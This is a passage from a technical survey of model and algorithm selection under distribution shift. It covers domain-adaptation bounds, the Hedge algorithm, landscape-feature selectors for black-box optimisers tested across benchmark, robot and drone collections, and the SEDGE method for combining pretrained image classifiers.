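A selector can still do well despite both results. Someone with good reason to consider world 1 nine times as likely as world 2 can choose A and expect to be right 90% of the time. A selector can also improve on familiar inputs without getting worse on unfamiliar ones. If every assignment of A or B as the right model for each unfamiliar input is equally likely, every selector will be right on half of those inputs on average, however well it did in training.

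A stronger guarantee requires a way to rule out one of the worlds or tell them apart. Labelled examples from the new source can provide this, as can a reliable check on answers. Such a check is why the time bound for parallel SAT portfolios holds on unfamiliar formulas. Without either, the guarantee must depend on an assumption linking the new inputs to the old ones.

### Assuming that the new source resembles the old one

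Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, bounded the error of a classifier on a new source; the journal printed the article in 2010. The bound applies to a selector if the label to predict is "which model is right". Take a pool of two and consider only the inputs on which exactly one of them is right. A selector *h* is then a two-class classifier, and its error is the share of these inputs that it sends to the wrong model. Leaving out a term for finite samples, the bound is

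error<sub>new</sub>(*h*) ≤ error<sub>old</sub>(*h*) + Δ + λ

Any two selectors of the type in use disagree at some rate on the old source and at some rate on the new one. Δ is the largest difference between these two rates that any pair can produce. λ is the lowest sum of errors on the old and new sources that a single selector of this type can achieve.

To prove the bound, let *h*\* be the selector that achieves λ. On the new source, *h* can be wrong only where *h*\* is wrong or the two disagree. They disagree there at most Δ more often than on the old source. On the old source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most error<sub>old</sub>(*h*) + error<sub>old</sub>(*h*\*). Combining these steps gives the bound.

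If the selector's error on the old source is 10%, Δ is 15 points and λ is 8, its error on the new source is at most 33%. In the first section's example, exactly one model was right on 30% of inputs and both were right on 60%. If those shares also held on the new source, the selector's overall accuracy would be at least 60 + 0.67 × 30 = 80.1%. If A also kept its 80% accuracy, the selector's guaranteed gain over A would be only 0.1 points. Once the three terms add up to 50%, the bound guarantees nothing better than choosing between the models at random.

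An experimenter can estimate Δ by training a classifier of a suitable type to tell old inputs from new ones. If the best such classifier mislabels 40% of the old inputs and 40% of the new ones, Δ is 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2. This doesn't require correct answers from the new source, but it does require knowing which inputs exactly one model gets right. When the models choose between two classes, these are the inputs on which they disagree. With more classes, both models can be wrong in different ways, so disagreement is only a rough guide.

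Measuring λ requires correct answers from the new source. λ is large when no single selector does well on both sources, for instance when inputs with the same features have different best solvers in each source. Better features can reduce λ by giving the selector more information with which to fit both sources, but they can also increase Δ by making the sources easier to tell apart.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* shows that both Δ and λ have to be small, because a small value of only one, even with a stable link, still allows the two worlds. It also shows that a common remedy, retraining with extra weight on the old inputs that most resemble the new ones, can backfire. Suppose a selector sees one feature, a number between 0 and 1, and can learn only a cut-off below which it chooses A and above which it chooses B. Training inputs are spread evenly, with B right between 0.7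 and 0.9 and A right everywhere else. The best cut-off is 0.7, which is wrong only above 0.9. Now a new source produces only inputs above 0.9. Retraining moves the cut-off to 1. If A is still right above 0.9, the retrained selector is always right and the original always wrong. If B is right there instead, the reverse is true. The old data and the unlabelled new inputs are the same in both cases.

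### Assuming that the new source is a mixture of old ones

Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2008), in *Domain Adaptation with Multiple Sources*, assumed instead that the new source mixes several old ones in unknown proportions. For each old source *i*, the input distribution *D<sub>i</sub>* is known, and there is a model whose expected loss on that source is at most ε. In their experiment, the sources were Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods, and the task was to predict the rating from the text.

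A fixed weighted average of the models can fail badly on a mixture of their sources. Suppose the first source produces only input *a*, with correct value 1, and the second produces only input *b*, with correct value 0. The first model always outputs 1 and the second always outputs 0, so each is perfect on its own source. On an even mixture of the sources, every fixed weighted average has a mean absolute error of one half.

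Mansour and colleagues instead weight each model by how likely its source is to have produced the input:

weight of model *i* on *x* = *z<sub>i</sub>D<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) / (*z*<sub>1</sub>*D*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) + … + *z<sub>k</sub>D<sub>k</sub>*(*x*))

If the *z<sub>i</sub>* are the true proportions of the mixture, each weight is the probability that *x* came from source *i*, and the expected loss of the weighted average is at most ε. If the proportions are unknown and the *z<sub>i</sub>* are set equal, the loss can rise to about *k*ε for *k* sources. Some choice of *z<sub>i</sub>* keeps the loss practically at ε on every mixture, but the 2008 proof shows only that this choice exists. *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation* (Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang, 2018) gives algorithms for finding it, including for cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers minimise in training.

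These results assume a convex loss, which excludes accuracy. But a selector can run only one model, chosen at random with the same weights as probabilities. If the weights are based on the true proportions, the selector's expected loss is the average of the models' losses on their own sources, weighted by those proportions. This average is also at most ε whether or not the loss is convex, so the guarantee covers accuracy too.

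In *Principled Model Routing for Unknown Mixtures of Source Domains*, Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2025) developed the idea into an algorithm that sends each input to one model. The algorithm's regret is its shortfall against the best possible choice. For any mixture of the old sources, they bound this regret by a weighted average of the lowest regrets on each source, plus a term that shrinks as data from those sources accumulate.

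The mixture assumption is restrictive because it lets only the proportions of the old sources change, so every input must be one that some old source could have produced. If no old source could have produced *x*, every *D<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) is zero and the formula is undefined. In their proof, Mansour and colleagues add a tiny amount to each weight, which turns the rule into an equal average on such inputs. *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Renyi Divergence* (2012) extends the guarantee to new sources that are not mixtures, with a bound that loosens as the new source gets further from a mixture. Queries of a kind absent from training, like those used to test language-model routers in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026), may be very far from any mixture.

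### When averaging is safer than picking

Averaging the models' predictions equally is a reasonable rule for inputs that no old source could have produced, provided the loss is convex. Suppose model A gives the correct answer probability 0.9 and model B gives it 0.1. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, so A's loss is 0.11 and B's is 2.30. Picking one at random, with equal chances, has an expected loss of 1.20. The average prediction gives the correct answer probability 0.5, for a loss of 0.69.

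The average's loss is never higher than the random pick's expected loss, because log loss is convex, so its value at the midpoint of two probabilities is at most the mean of its values at the two. The same holds for squared error, and for unequal weights if the random pick uses them as probabilities. The average can still do much worse than the better model, which has a loss of 0.11 here. But someone who cannot tell which model is better would get a loss of either 0.11 or 2.30 by choosing one, and 0.69 by averaging, whichever model is better.

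There is no such guarantee for accuracy. Suppose there are two classes, and model A gives the correct one a probability of 0.6 while model B gives it 0.1. The average is 0.35, so the averaged prediction is wrong, while picking a model at random would be right half the time. If every unfamiliar input were like this, averaging would score 0% and random picking 50%, though averaging would still have the lower log loss (1.05 against 1.41). Averaging fails here because the wrong model is more confident than the right one. If A gave the correct class 0.95 instead, the average would be 0.525 and the averaged prediction would be right every time.

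### Learning from feedback with Hedge

Equal weights ignore what happens after deployment. Freund and Schapire (1995), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, introduced Hedge, an algorithm that adjusts the weights as results come in. Each of *N* models starts with weight 1/*N*. For each input, Hedge does the following:

1. It scales the weights to add up to 1 and picks a model with these probabilities. If the loss is convex, it can average the models' predictions instead.
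2. It receives the loss of every model, a number between 0 and 1.
3. It multiplies each model's weight by *β* raised to the power of that model's loss, where *β* is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, each error multiplies a model's weight by *β*. With *β* = 0.958, a model that has made 50 more errors than another has about 12% of the other's weight.

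The guarantee compares Hedge's total expected loss over *T* inputs with that of the best single model in hindsight. Freund and Schapire showed that the difference, called regret, is at most √(2*T* ln *N*) + ln *N* for a suitable *β*. For 10 models and 10,000 inputs, the bound is about 217.

A slightly sharper argument halves the figure. Write *β* as *e*<sup>−*η*</sup>. By a standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, the logarithm of the total weight falls on each input by at least *η* times Hedge's expected loss, minus *η*²/8. At the end, the total weight is still at least that of the best model, which is *e*<sup>−*ηL*</sup>/*N* if its total loss is *L*. Combining these gives

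Hedge's expected loss ≤ *L* + (ln *N*)/*η* + *ηT*/8

and the best choice of *η* makes the regret at most √(*T* ln *N* / 2), or about 107 losses in the example. If the best of the ten models is wrong on 2,000 of the 10,000 inputs, Hedge's expected number of errors is at most 2,107.

The bound holds for any sequence of inputs, even if an adversary sets the losses after seeing the weights. This is consistent with the two-worlds argument because Hedge gets feedback that distinguishes the two worlds. That feedback requires running all ten models on every input and having someone supply the correct answer each time. The pool also has to be finite. Gupta and Roughgarden showed that for some natural infinite families of algorithms, no online method can keep its regret small in every case.

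Hedge's guarantee also compares it only with the best fixed model, not with a selector. Suppose inputs alternate between two kinds, one that only model A gets right and one that only model B gets right. Each model is wrong on 5,000 of 10,000 inputs, so Hedge could make about 5,059 errors and still meet its guarantee, while a selector that recognised the two kinds would make none.

The guarantee is even less helpful when the shift comes late. Suppose A is wrong on 900 of the first 9,000 inputs and B on 1,800, but B is right and A wrong on all of the last 1,000, which come from a new source. B finishes with 1,800 errors and A with 1,900, so Hedge's expected total is at most about 1,859. But Hedge mostly follows A until B catches up, which takes 900 of the new inputs. With *η* chosen for 10,000 inputs, Hedge meets the guarantee even though it gets nearly 900 of the 1,000 unfamiliar inputs wrong.

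A user who can detect the new source can avoid this delay by starting a fresh copy of Hedge for it. The copy starts by weighting the models equally, regardless of their earlier records. With ten models and *η* chosen for the number of inputs, its regret is at most about 11 errors over the first 100 inputs from the new source, or about 34 over the first 1,000.

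## Numerical optimisers moved from one problem collection to another

Engineers often need to minimise a function that they can evaluate but cannot inspect, which is called black-box optimisation. For example, someone planning a drone's flight can simulate a path and score it without having a formula that links the score to the path's coordinates. An optimiser proposes points, receives the function's values there, and uses them to choose the next points. Because one evaluation can be a slow simulation, researchers usually measure how long an optimiser takes by counting evaluations instead of seconds.

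No optimiser is best on every function, so selection makes sense for the same reason as with SAT solvers. Different people have assembled several collections of test problems for different purposes. Researchers can train a selector on one collection, test it on another, and run every optimiser in the pool there to find out which choices would have been best. The inputs change much more between these collections than between one year's SAT formulas and the next.

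### Features of an unknown function

A SAT selector can read the formula before it chooses a solver. A black-box function offers nothing to read, so the selector has to spend evaluations to learn anything about it. The usual method is exploratory landscape analysis (ELA), which Olaf Mersmann and colleagues introduced in 2011. A selector based on ELA takes these steps:

1. It spreads sample points over the search space, often 50 per variable, which makes 250 for a function of five variables.
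2. It evaluates the function at each point.
3. It computes features from the points and their values.
4. A trained model predicts each optimiser's score from the features, and the selector runs the optimiser with the best prediction.

One feature is the skewness of the values. Another measures how well a linear regression fits them and is highest on a plain slope. Others measure whether the best points lie close together, which suggests one broad valley, or far apart, which suggests several.

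The evaluations used for sampling are negligible if the optimiser then needs a million, but on a simple function 250 evaluations can be more than the optimisation takes. Tanabe (2021), in *Benchmarking Feature-based Algorithm Selection Systems for Black-box Numerical Optimization*, points out that most earlier studies did not count the sampling evaluations in the selector's score.

Most research on selection uses the Black-Box Optimization Benchmarking suite (BBOB). It has 24 functions, each built to pose particular difficulties, such as many local minima. Each function comes in many instances, which are shifted, rotated or rescaled versions of it. The other common suite, CEC, takes its functions from the competitions of the IEEE Congress on Evolutionary Computation. Both are synthetic, and BBOB's designers meant it for comparing optimisers. *Benchmarking that Matters* (2025) lists algorithm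 selection among the unintended uses of such suites.

### An early success on BBOB

Kerschke and Trautmann (2017), in *Automated Algorithm Selection on Continuous Black-Box Problems By Combining Exploratory Landscape Analysis*, showed that selection could work here. They chose a pool of 12 optimisers from 129 with published results on BBOB. Their 96 problems were the 24 BBOB functions, each with two, three, five and ten variables. They scored each optimiser on each problem by dividing the total evaluations across all runs by the number of successful runs, then dividing the result by the lowest such result in the pool for that problem. Lower scores are therefore better, and the oracle scores 1.

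The best single optimiser, HCMA, averaged 30.37. It is a hybrid of several search methods and was the only optimiser to solve every problem at least once. The best selector from an initial round averaged 16.67, closing 47% of the gap, and a version with more features averaged 14.24, closing 55%. Both selectors' averages include the sampling effort.

Those averages depend heavily on one problem, a three-dimensional function on which HCMA scored 1,766. That score contributes more than 18 of the 30 points in HCMA's average. The selector from the initial round avoided HCMA there, but its average in two, five and ten dimensions was slightly worse than HCMA's because of the extra sampling it needed. Kerschke and Trautmann could not tell whether HCMA itself or a technical fault had caused the 1,766. To check that their result did not depend on it, they removed the problem and trained new selectors.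 The best of these averaged 7.9 against 12.1 for HCMA and beat it in all four dimensions, with a gap closed of 0.38. The gain is real but somewhat overstated, because they trained dozens of selectors and reported the best.

The selectors strongly favoured HCMA. It was the best optimiser on 14 of the 96 problems, but the selector from the initial round chose it on 76 and the version with more features chose it on 44.

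For each test, Kerschke and Trautmann left one function in one dimension out of the training data. They kept the same function in the other three dimensions, so the selector had usually been trained on a problem closely related to the test problem.

### Splitting by instance or by function

The most common test on BBOB is even more lenient. It leaves out one instance of every function, so the training data contain shifted and rotated copies of each test problem. Random splits of SAT formulas, as in ASlib, have the same weakness when the formulas come in families. A stricter BBOB test leaves out all instances of a function.

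Tanabe compared these tests using Kerschke and Trautmann's pool of 12 optimisers. The table gives results in two dimensions for a selector that votes between pairs of optimisers after a short presolving run. The scores are again relative to the best optimiser for each function, though Tanabe counts failed runs differently. Each selector score is the median of 31 runs.

| What the training data include | Selector | Best single optimiser |
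|---|---|---|
| Other instances of the test function | 3.53 | 5.81 |
| The test function in other dimensions | 7.36 | 5.81 |
| Only other functions | 11.58 | 5.81 |

The selector comfortably beats the best single optimiser in the first row but takes twice as many evaluations as that optimiser in the last. The middle row is the kind of test that Kerschke and Trautmann used, and its results vary. In five dimensions the selector won, with 2.92 against 4.49.

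The selector's results are also erratic when it is trained only on other functions. In ten dimensions, without presolving, its average score ranged from 7.10 to 542.62 over 31 runs that differed only by chance. The best single optimiser scored 6.76, so even the selector's best run was worse. The large scores came from failures on functions with many local minima.

Petelin and Cenikj (2025) showed in *The Pitfalls of Benchmarking in Algorithm Selection* why splitting by instance is so lenient. They ran five optimisers on 15 instances of each BBOB function in five dimensions and trained random forests to predict the optimisers' ranks. One forest used 85 ELA features. Another used arbitrary statistics that ignore where the sample points lie, such as the median of the sines of the function values. A third received only the number of the BBOB function. They scored each forest by the share of optimiser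 pairs it put in the wrong order.

With the split by instance, random ordering was wrong on about 50% of pairs and a fixed ordering by average rank on about 30%. The ELA features reduced the error to 10%, but the arbitrary statistics reduced it to 13% and the function's number alone to 5%. Instances of one function suit the same optimisers, so a forest can identify the function and reuse the ordering it learned from other instances. When Petelin and Cenikj instead held out whole functions, every method except random ordering did about equally well, including the fixed ordering.

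They add that this shows only that the usual test cannot distinguish useful features from useless ones, not that the ELA features are useless. The strict test is also flawed, because BBOB has only 24 functions and its designers made them different from one another, so a held-out function is unlike the rest. A selector with more varied training data might do better. However, *On Constructing Algorithm Portfolios in Algorithm Selection for Computationally Expensive Black-box Optimization* (2024) notes that real problems can also be unlike all 24 functions, and in that case the strict test is more realistic.

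Accurate predictions can also mislead. Petelin and Cenikj trained a forest to predict how far from the minimum each optimiser would end up, using only the range of the sampled values. On held-out functions, its error was at least ten times smaller than that of always predicting the average, but it ranked the optimisers no better. This is because the range reflects the function's scale. Making all values a thousand times larger does the same to every optimiser's error, but doesn't change which optimiser is best.

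### From synthetic functions to robots and drones

Cenikj, Tuba and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Real-World Generalizability of Algorithm Selection Models*, tested selectors on applied problems that had no part in their training. They used four collections:

- BBOB, with 20 instances of each of its 24 functions.
- CEC, with 15 instances of each of 47 functions.
- 400 robot problems, which ask for a trajectory through two to eight positions.
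- 400 drone problems, which ask for a flight path around 5 to 20 obstacles.

Cenikj and colleagues ran eight optimisers ten times on every problem in 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30 dimensions. The budget fell from 20,000 evaluations in 6 dimensions to 4,000 in 30. They then trained a random forest on one collection to predict all eight optimisers' scores from 62 ELA features, and tested it on all four collections. They kept all instances of each synthetic function on the same side of any train-test split.

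An optimiser's score on a run is its result rescaled so that the best of the eight results scores 0 and the worst scores 1. If the best path found has an objective value of 100, the worst 300 and this optimiser's 150, its score is 0.25. The selector's score on a problem is 1 minus the difference between the average score of the optimiser it chose and that of the best optimiser. If those averages are 0.25 and 0.05, the selector scores 0.8. A selector that always chooses the best optimiser scores 1, and one that always chooses the worst scores 0 or close to it.

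For every problem, the baseline predicts each optimiser's training average, so it always chooses the same optimiser. That optimiser is the usual best single model, chosen on the old collection and used on the new one.

In 6 dimensions, most transfers gained nothing over this baseline, but the selector trained on CEC gained as much as 0.8 on the drones. Selectors trained on the robots or drones gained slightly on BBOB and CEC. Transfers succeeded more often in higher dimensions, though still only between some pairs of collections. The table lists the gains that Cenikj and colleagues report alongside the optimiser that did best on average in each collection.

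| Dimensions | BBOB and CEC | Robots | Drones | Transfers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | EBOwithCMAR | APGSK-IMODE | APGSK-IMODE | CEC to drones; slightly, robots and drones to BBOB and CEC |
| 12 | EBOwithCMAR | EBOwithCMAR | EA4eig | BBOB and CEC to drones |
| 18 | EBOwithCMAR | AGSK | EA4eig | BBOB and CEC to drones; robots to BBOB and CEC |
| 24 and 30 | EA4eig | AGSK | EA4eig | From robots, by 0.1 to 0.2; slightly, BBOB to robots |

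Every gain in the table is between collections with different best optimisers. This makes sense, because if two collections share a best optimiser, the baseline is already strong on the new collection and leaves little to gain. Cenikj and colleagues cite an earlier study in which selectors also failed to beat the baseline when the two collections had the same best optimiser and similar patterns of performance.

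The selector could gain 0.8 only if the baseline scored 0.2 or less, so the optimiser chosen on CEC must have been close to the worst of the eight on those drone problems. Almost any other choice would have been a large improvement. EA4eig, for example, did nearly as well as the favourite on CEC and came within 0.012 of the best average on the drone problems. Using EA4eig everywhere would have avoided the failure without a selector.

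The selector worked as a hedge, in that it protected its user from a bad default. But the result doesn't show that it could distinguish one drone problem from another. Showing that would require comparing it with the single optimiser that performs best across the drone problems.

### Scaling, sample size and merged training

Cenikj and colleagues computed the features from the original data, from data with the function values rescaled to between 0 and 1, and from data with the variables rescaled as well. They also compared samples of 10,000 points with samples of 50 points per variable.

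For selectors trained on CEC and tested on the 6-dimensional drone problems, rescaling cut the gain from as much as 0.8 to between 0.1 and 0.4. Cenikj and colleagues infer that the absolute scale carried useful information. The larger gain without rescaling may also have been luck. A decision tree treats a value outside its training range like the nearest value in that range, so unscaled drone problems could all end up in the same branch, which might happen to favour a suitable optimiser.

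The other transfers show no consistent pattern. In 18 dimensions, the transfer from BBOB to the drones worked without scaling and with the small sample. In 24 and 30 dimensions, the slight gains from BBOB to the robots came with scaling and the small sample. Cenikj and colleagues suggest that a coarser sample keeps the features from capturing details specific to one collection. Even if they are right, a user would have to choose a variant before seeing results on the new problems, and these experiments provide no rule for choosing one.

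In a final experiment, Cenikj and colleagues merged the four collections, using one instance of each synthetic function, and split the result into training and test sets. Every version of the selector then beat the baseline. They conclude that training on all the collections is the better way to handle real problems, which is probably true for problems that resemble one of the four. But each collection now appears in both the training and test sets, and hundreds of robot and drone problems outnumber the 71 synthetic functions. A selector could succeed just by recognising the collection and choosing the optimiser that usually does best on it, much as the forest given only the function's number did on BBOB. The result fits the theory of new sources that mix old ones, but it doesn't show how the selector would perform on a fifth collection.

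### Selectors that learn the favourite

Cenikj and colleagues also counted how often each selector predicted each optimiser to be best. In 6 dimensions, a selector trained on BBOB picked EBOwithCMAR 90% of the time. One trained on the drone problems picked APGSK-IMODE 96% of the time, although EA4eig was almost as good on those problems on average.

This is sensible given the training data, because when one optimiser dominates, predicting that it will win is usually right, and a forest will predict something else only if the features give strong evidence for it. The selector then makes nearly the same choices as the baseline, which is why it so often fails to do better. Apart from the sampling it requires, such a selector has little downside on familiar problems, but it is hardly a hedge, because it fails wherever the dominant optimiser fails. Routers for language models can go wrong in the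 same way, by learning which model is strongest on average.

In *MA-BBOB*, Vermetten, Ye and colleagues (2023) checked whether the features helped their selector by also training one on randomly shuffled labels, so that it could learn how often each optimiser wins but not on which functions. In two dimensions, this selector still beat every optimiser in the pool except the best one, so beating most of the pool is not evidence that the features help. The check takes one extra training run and would be just as informative in other fields.

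### Where the features fall short

If the features captured what matters to an optimiser, problems with similar features would have similar best-performing optimisers, whichever collection they came from. The earlier cross-collection study that Cenikj and colleagues cite found problems with similar features but different best-performing optimisers. These problems resemble the chip-verification formula described above, which had the features of a random formula.

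Vermetten and colleagues built MA-BBOB, a generator that allows a finer test. It blends BBOB functions in chosen proportions, three or four at a time on average, and places the minimum at random. They trained a selector on BBOB and tested it on 1,000 blends in five dimensions. The selector performed worse than the best single optimiser, a version of CMA-ES, which is a widely used evolutionary method. Removing that optimiser from the pool did not help much. The blends were too unfamiliar to the selector even though they were made only from BBOB functions.

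Vermetten and colleagues also trained a selector on the blending proportions instead of the ELA features, with blends in both the training and the test data. It chose better than the ELA selector, so the proportions must contain information about something that affects the optimisers and that the features lack. An earlier conference paper on the same generator, *MA-BBOB* (2023), compared the two kinds of input for predicting performance and found the ELA features especially weak when the training data came from BBOB alone.

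Blends also let researchers increase the shift gradually. *How Far Out of Distribution Can We Go With ELA Features* (Petelin and Cenikj, 2023) trained on BBOB and tested on blends at increasing distances from it. According to Cenikj and colleagues' summary, the predictions were good for functions close to the training ones, got substantially worse with distance, and ended up about as good as always predicting the average ranks. The selector therefore lost its advantage gradually, until a fixed choice would have done about as well without any sampling.

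The robot and drone problems are probably further away than any blend. Cenikj and colleagues measured the distance between two collections by pooling their problems and pairing them so that the features within each pair were as close as possible. If the collections overlapped completely, many pairs would contain one problem from each. In 6 dimensions, the number of mixed pairs was mostly between 0 and 6% of the maximum. In 30 dimensions, it reached 69% for BBOB and CEC but stayed near zero for many other combinations.

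Rescaling and smaller samples made the collections overlap more but did not consistently improve selection. This is consistent with the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, because making two sources look alike lowers Δ but not necessarily λ.

Changing how a function is sampled can also cause a shift in its features. Renau, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Exploratory Landscape Analysis is Strongly Sensitive to the Sampling Strategy*, trained decision trees to recognise BBOB functions from their features. They placed the sample points either at random or by a centred Latin hypercube design, which spreads them evenly along each variable. With 3,125 random points in both training and testing, the trees were right 99.3% of the time. When the test points came from the hypercube design instead, accuracy fell to 34.1%, although the functions were the same.

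The mismatch in sampling methods did more harm with larger samples. With 30 points, accuracy was about 93% with or without the mismatch. With 300, the mismatch reduced accuracy from 98.7% to 54.0%. Renau and colleagues explain that feature values converge as the sample grows, but to different values for different sampling methods. With few points, noise hides the difference. Computing features from existing evaluations instead of a fresh sample may therefore give the selector unfamiliar inputs even for a familiar function.

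Better features could stay the same when a problem changes in ways that do not affect the optimisers. Many optimisers only compare values, so they behave identically if, for example, every value is cubed, which preserves the order of the points. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) applied order-preserving transformations and found that they changed all 48 Deep-ELA features, which a neural network computes. A selector could then mistake a familiar problem for a new one. Features computed from the ranks of the values avoid this. In the study, these features gave the least accurate predictions on the original test functions, but the most accurate on the transformed functions for two of the groups examined.

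The values themselves evidently help a selector on familiar functions, but relying on them makes it fragile. Using ranks instead sacrifices some accuracy on those functions to protect against one known kind of change. It would not help with a robot problem whose ranks are also unlike any in BBOB.

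## Matching pretrained image classifiers to pictures from unseen domains

A classifier trained on photographs often makes more mistakes when labelling drawings of the same objects. A domain is one source or style of images, such as sketches or the pictures from one wildlife camera, and domain generalisation is the task of building a system that can handle a new domain without seeing any examples from it. Anyone can download dozens of image classifiers pretrained on large collections, and these models differ in which unfamiliar images they get right. Two related systems, SEDGE and SIMPLE, learn which models to rely on for each image.

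### Training on some domains and testing on another

The usual test is DomainBed, a benchmark suite that Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz introduced in 2020. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) and *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) describe the five DomainBed datasets that most studies use.

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Domains |
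|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 9,991 | 7 | Art, cartoons, photographs, sketches |
| VLCS | 10,729 | 5 | Four existing image collections |
| OfficeHome | 15,588 | 65 | Art, clip art, product pictures, real-world pictures |
| TerraIncognita | 24,788 | 10 | Four wildlife camera locations |
| DomainNet | 586,575 | 345 | Six styles, from paintings to quick drawings |

The experimenter trains on all domains but one and measures accuracy on the one left out. On PACS, for example, one round trains on art, cartoons and photographs and tests on sketches. The experimenter repeats this for each domain and averages the accuracies to get the dataset's score. A fifth of the training images are used to choose settings, so the left-out domain doesn't influence that choice either. Overall averages weight the five datasets equally, although DomainNet has almost 59 times as many images as PACS.

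A left-out domain is a held-out family for whatever the experimenter trains, but the pretrained models may already have been trained on similar images. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* reports an average accuracy of 28.0% for ResNet-50, a standard network, without pretraining, and 73.6% for a model from OpenAI's CLIP family, which was pretrained on images paired with captions. The two models also differ in design, but that is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

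The photographs in PACS are an especially weak test because they resemble ImageNet, the labelled photographs that developers most often use for pretraining. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) found that ordinary training and two specialised methods all scored between 95.0% and 95.2% on these photographs, and concluded that the pretrained network was already close to its maximum accuracy.

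### How SEDGE weights its models

Most domain generalisation methods fine-tune a pretrained model, or continue training it, on the available domains, which can damage what it learned in pretraining. *Domain Generalization using Pretrained Models without Fine-tuning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced SEDGE, which leaves every pretrained model unchanged. The smaller of its two pools has 15 models pretrained on ImageNet, from AlexNet (2012) to the far larger MAE-ViT-Huge. The other pool adds two CLIP models.

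For a new image, SEDGE takes these steps:

1. A frozen ResNet-34 turns the image into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes it.
2. SEDGE also has a learned embedding for each model in the pool. Two learned matrices map the image and model embeddings into a common space, where SEDGE sets negative entries to zero.
3. It multiplies the image's entries by each model's entries and adds up the products. The sum is that model's matching score.
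4. A further layer and a softmax function turn the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.
5. SEDGE keeps the six models with the largest weights, applies a second softmax to those weights, and runs the six models.
6. A label adapter converts each model's output into scores for the dataset's classes. SEDGE adds these up using the weights and predicts the class with the highest total.

The models need a label adapter because they were trained on different classes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, including many breeds of dog, while PACS has one class for all dogs. The adapter is a linear formula that can learn to count evidence for any breed as evidence for "dog". Models pretrained on the same dataset share one adapter.

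SEDGE combines models instead of selecting one, and its formulas keep the combination fairly even. In step 4, if *a<sub>k</sub>* is the last layer's output for model *k*, SEDGE applies the softmax to ln(1 + *e*<sup>*a<sub>k</sub>*</sup>), which gives

*w<sub>k</sub>* = (1 + *e*<sup>*a<sub>k</sub>*</sup>) / ((1 + *e*<sup>*a*<sub>1</sub></sup>) + … + (1 + *e*<sup>*a<sub>K</sub>*</sup>))

for a pool of *K* models. The 1 in each bracket prevents any model's weight from dropping to zero in this step. The second softmax takes these weights as its inputs, and because they all lie between 0 and 1, it evens them out. Even if the first softmax gave one model practically all the weight, the second would leave it only *e*/(*e* + 5), or 35%, and give 13% to each of the other five. The per-image decision is therefore mostly about which six models to include.

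In training, SEDGE adjusts only the label adapters and the network that produces the weights. One part of its loss pulls each model's weight towards the probability it gives the correct class. The other parts reward correct classification by the weighted models and by their combination. This resembles training a correctness predictor, except that the weights have to add up to 1. If all 15 models give the correct class the same probability, the first part of the loss is lowest when each has a weight of 1/15, whether that probability is 0.9 or 0.1. The weights therefore cannot be used to detect that an image is too unfamiliar for the whole pool, and SEDGE has no fallback for that case.

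Training takes very little computation. On PACS, Li and colleagues measured 19 seconds of back-propagation, the step that adjusts a network's parameters, compared with 3.4 hours for fine-tuning ResNet-50.

### Results with two pools

With the 15 ImageNet models, SEDGE averaged 69.4% across the five datasets. Ordinary fine-tuning averaged 63.8%, and six specialised methods scored between 62.6% and 64.1%. The strongest competitors were SWAD (66.9%), which averages a network's parameters over the course of training, and EoA (68.0%), which combines six networks averaged in a similar way. Adding the two CLIP models raised SEDGE's average to 74.1%, compared with 72.7% for EoA+, a version of EoA that starts from a model pretrained on much more data.

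These comparisons mix the effect of weighting with that of using different models, since SWAD and EoA start from ResNet-50. On OfficeHome, SEDGE with the smaller pool beats EoA by 7.4 points, but the best single model in that pool already beats EoA by 5.8. On PACS, SEDGE with the same pool trails EoA by 4.5 points and also does worse than ordinary fine-tuning. Li and colleagues report that SEDGE needs about half as much computation per image as EoA. This is surprising because MAE-ViT-Huge, which often received one of the largest weights, is about four times the size of EoA's six networks combined.

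Comparing with the best single model in the same pool is more informative. Li and colleagues trained a separate label adapter for each model and reported the model that did best on the test data, which they call a "cheating" upper bound. This baseline is harder to beat than the usual best single model, because a user would have to choose a model without seeing the test results.

| Dataset | Best single of 15 | SEDGE with 15 | Best single of 17 | SEDGE with 17 |
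|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 79.7% | 84.1% | 95.4% | 96.1% |
| VLCS | 73.6% | 79.8% | 82.0% | 82.2% |
| OfficeHome | 78.3% | 79.9% | 78.3% | 80.7% |
| TerraIncognita | 49.2% | 56.8% | 49.2% | 56.8% |
| DomainNet | 32.5% | 46.3% | 52.6% | 54.7% |
| Average | 62.7% | 69.4% | 71.5% | 74.1% |

SEDGE beats the baseline on every dataset with both pools, but adding the CLIP models shrinks its average lead from 6.7 points to 2.6. On PACS, adding them raises the best single model's accuracy by 15.7 points, and SEDGE then adds 0.7 points. More than half of the total gain with the larger pool comes from TerraIncognita, and without that dataset the average lead would be about 1.4 points.

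Choosing a model for each image may gain little on PACS. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* compares a pretrained model used without further training with one trained for domain generalisation, on 8,621 PACS images that it classes as covered by pretraining. The first was right on 97.6% of them and the second on 96.3%. Exactly one was right on 249 images, so an oracle choosing between the two would have reached only 98.4%.

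### The missing control

SEDGE could beat the best single model without matching models to images, because averaging can help whenever models make different errors. A combination can be right when every member is wrong. Suppose two models both give the correct class a probability of 0.4, and each gives 0.5 to a different wrong class and 0.1 to the other model's wrong class. Both models are wrong, but their average is right, with 0.4 for the correct class and 0.3 for each wrong one. The oracle that picks one model per image is therefore not an upper bound for SEDGE.

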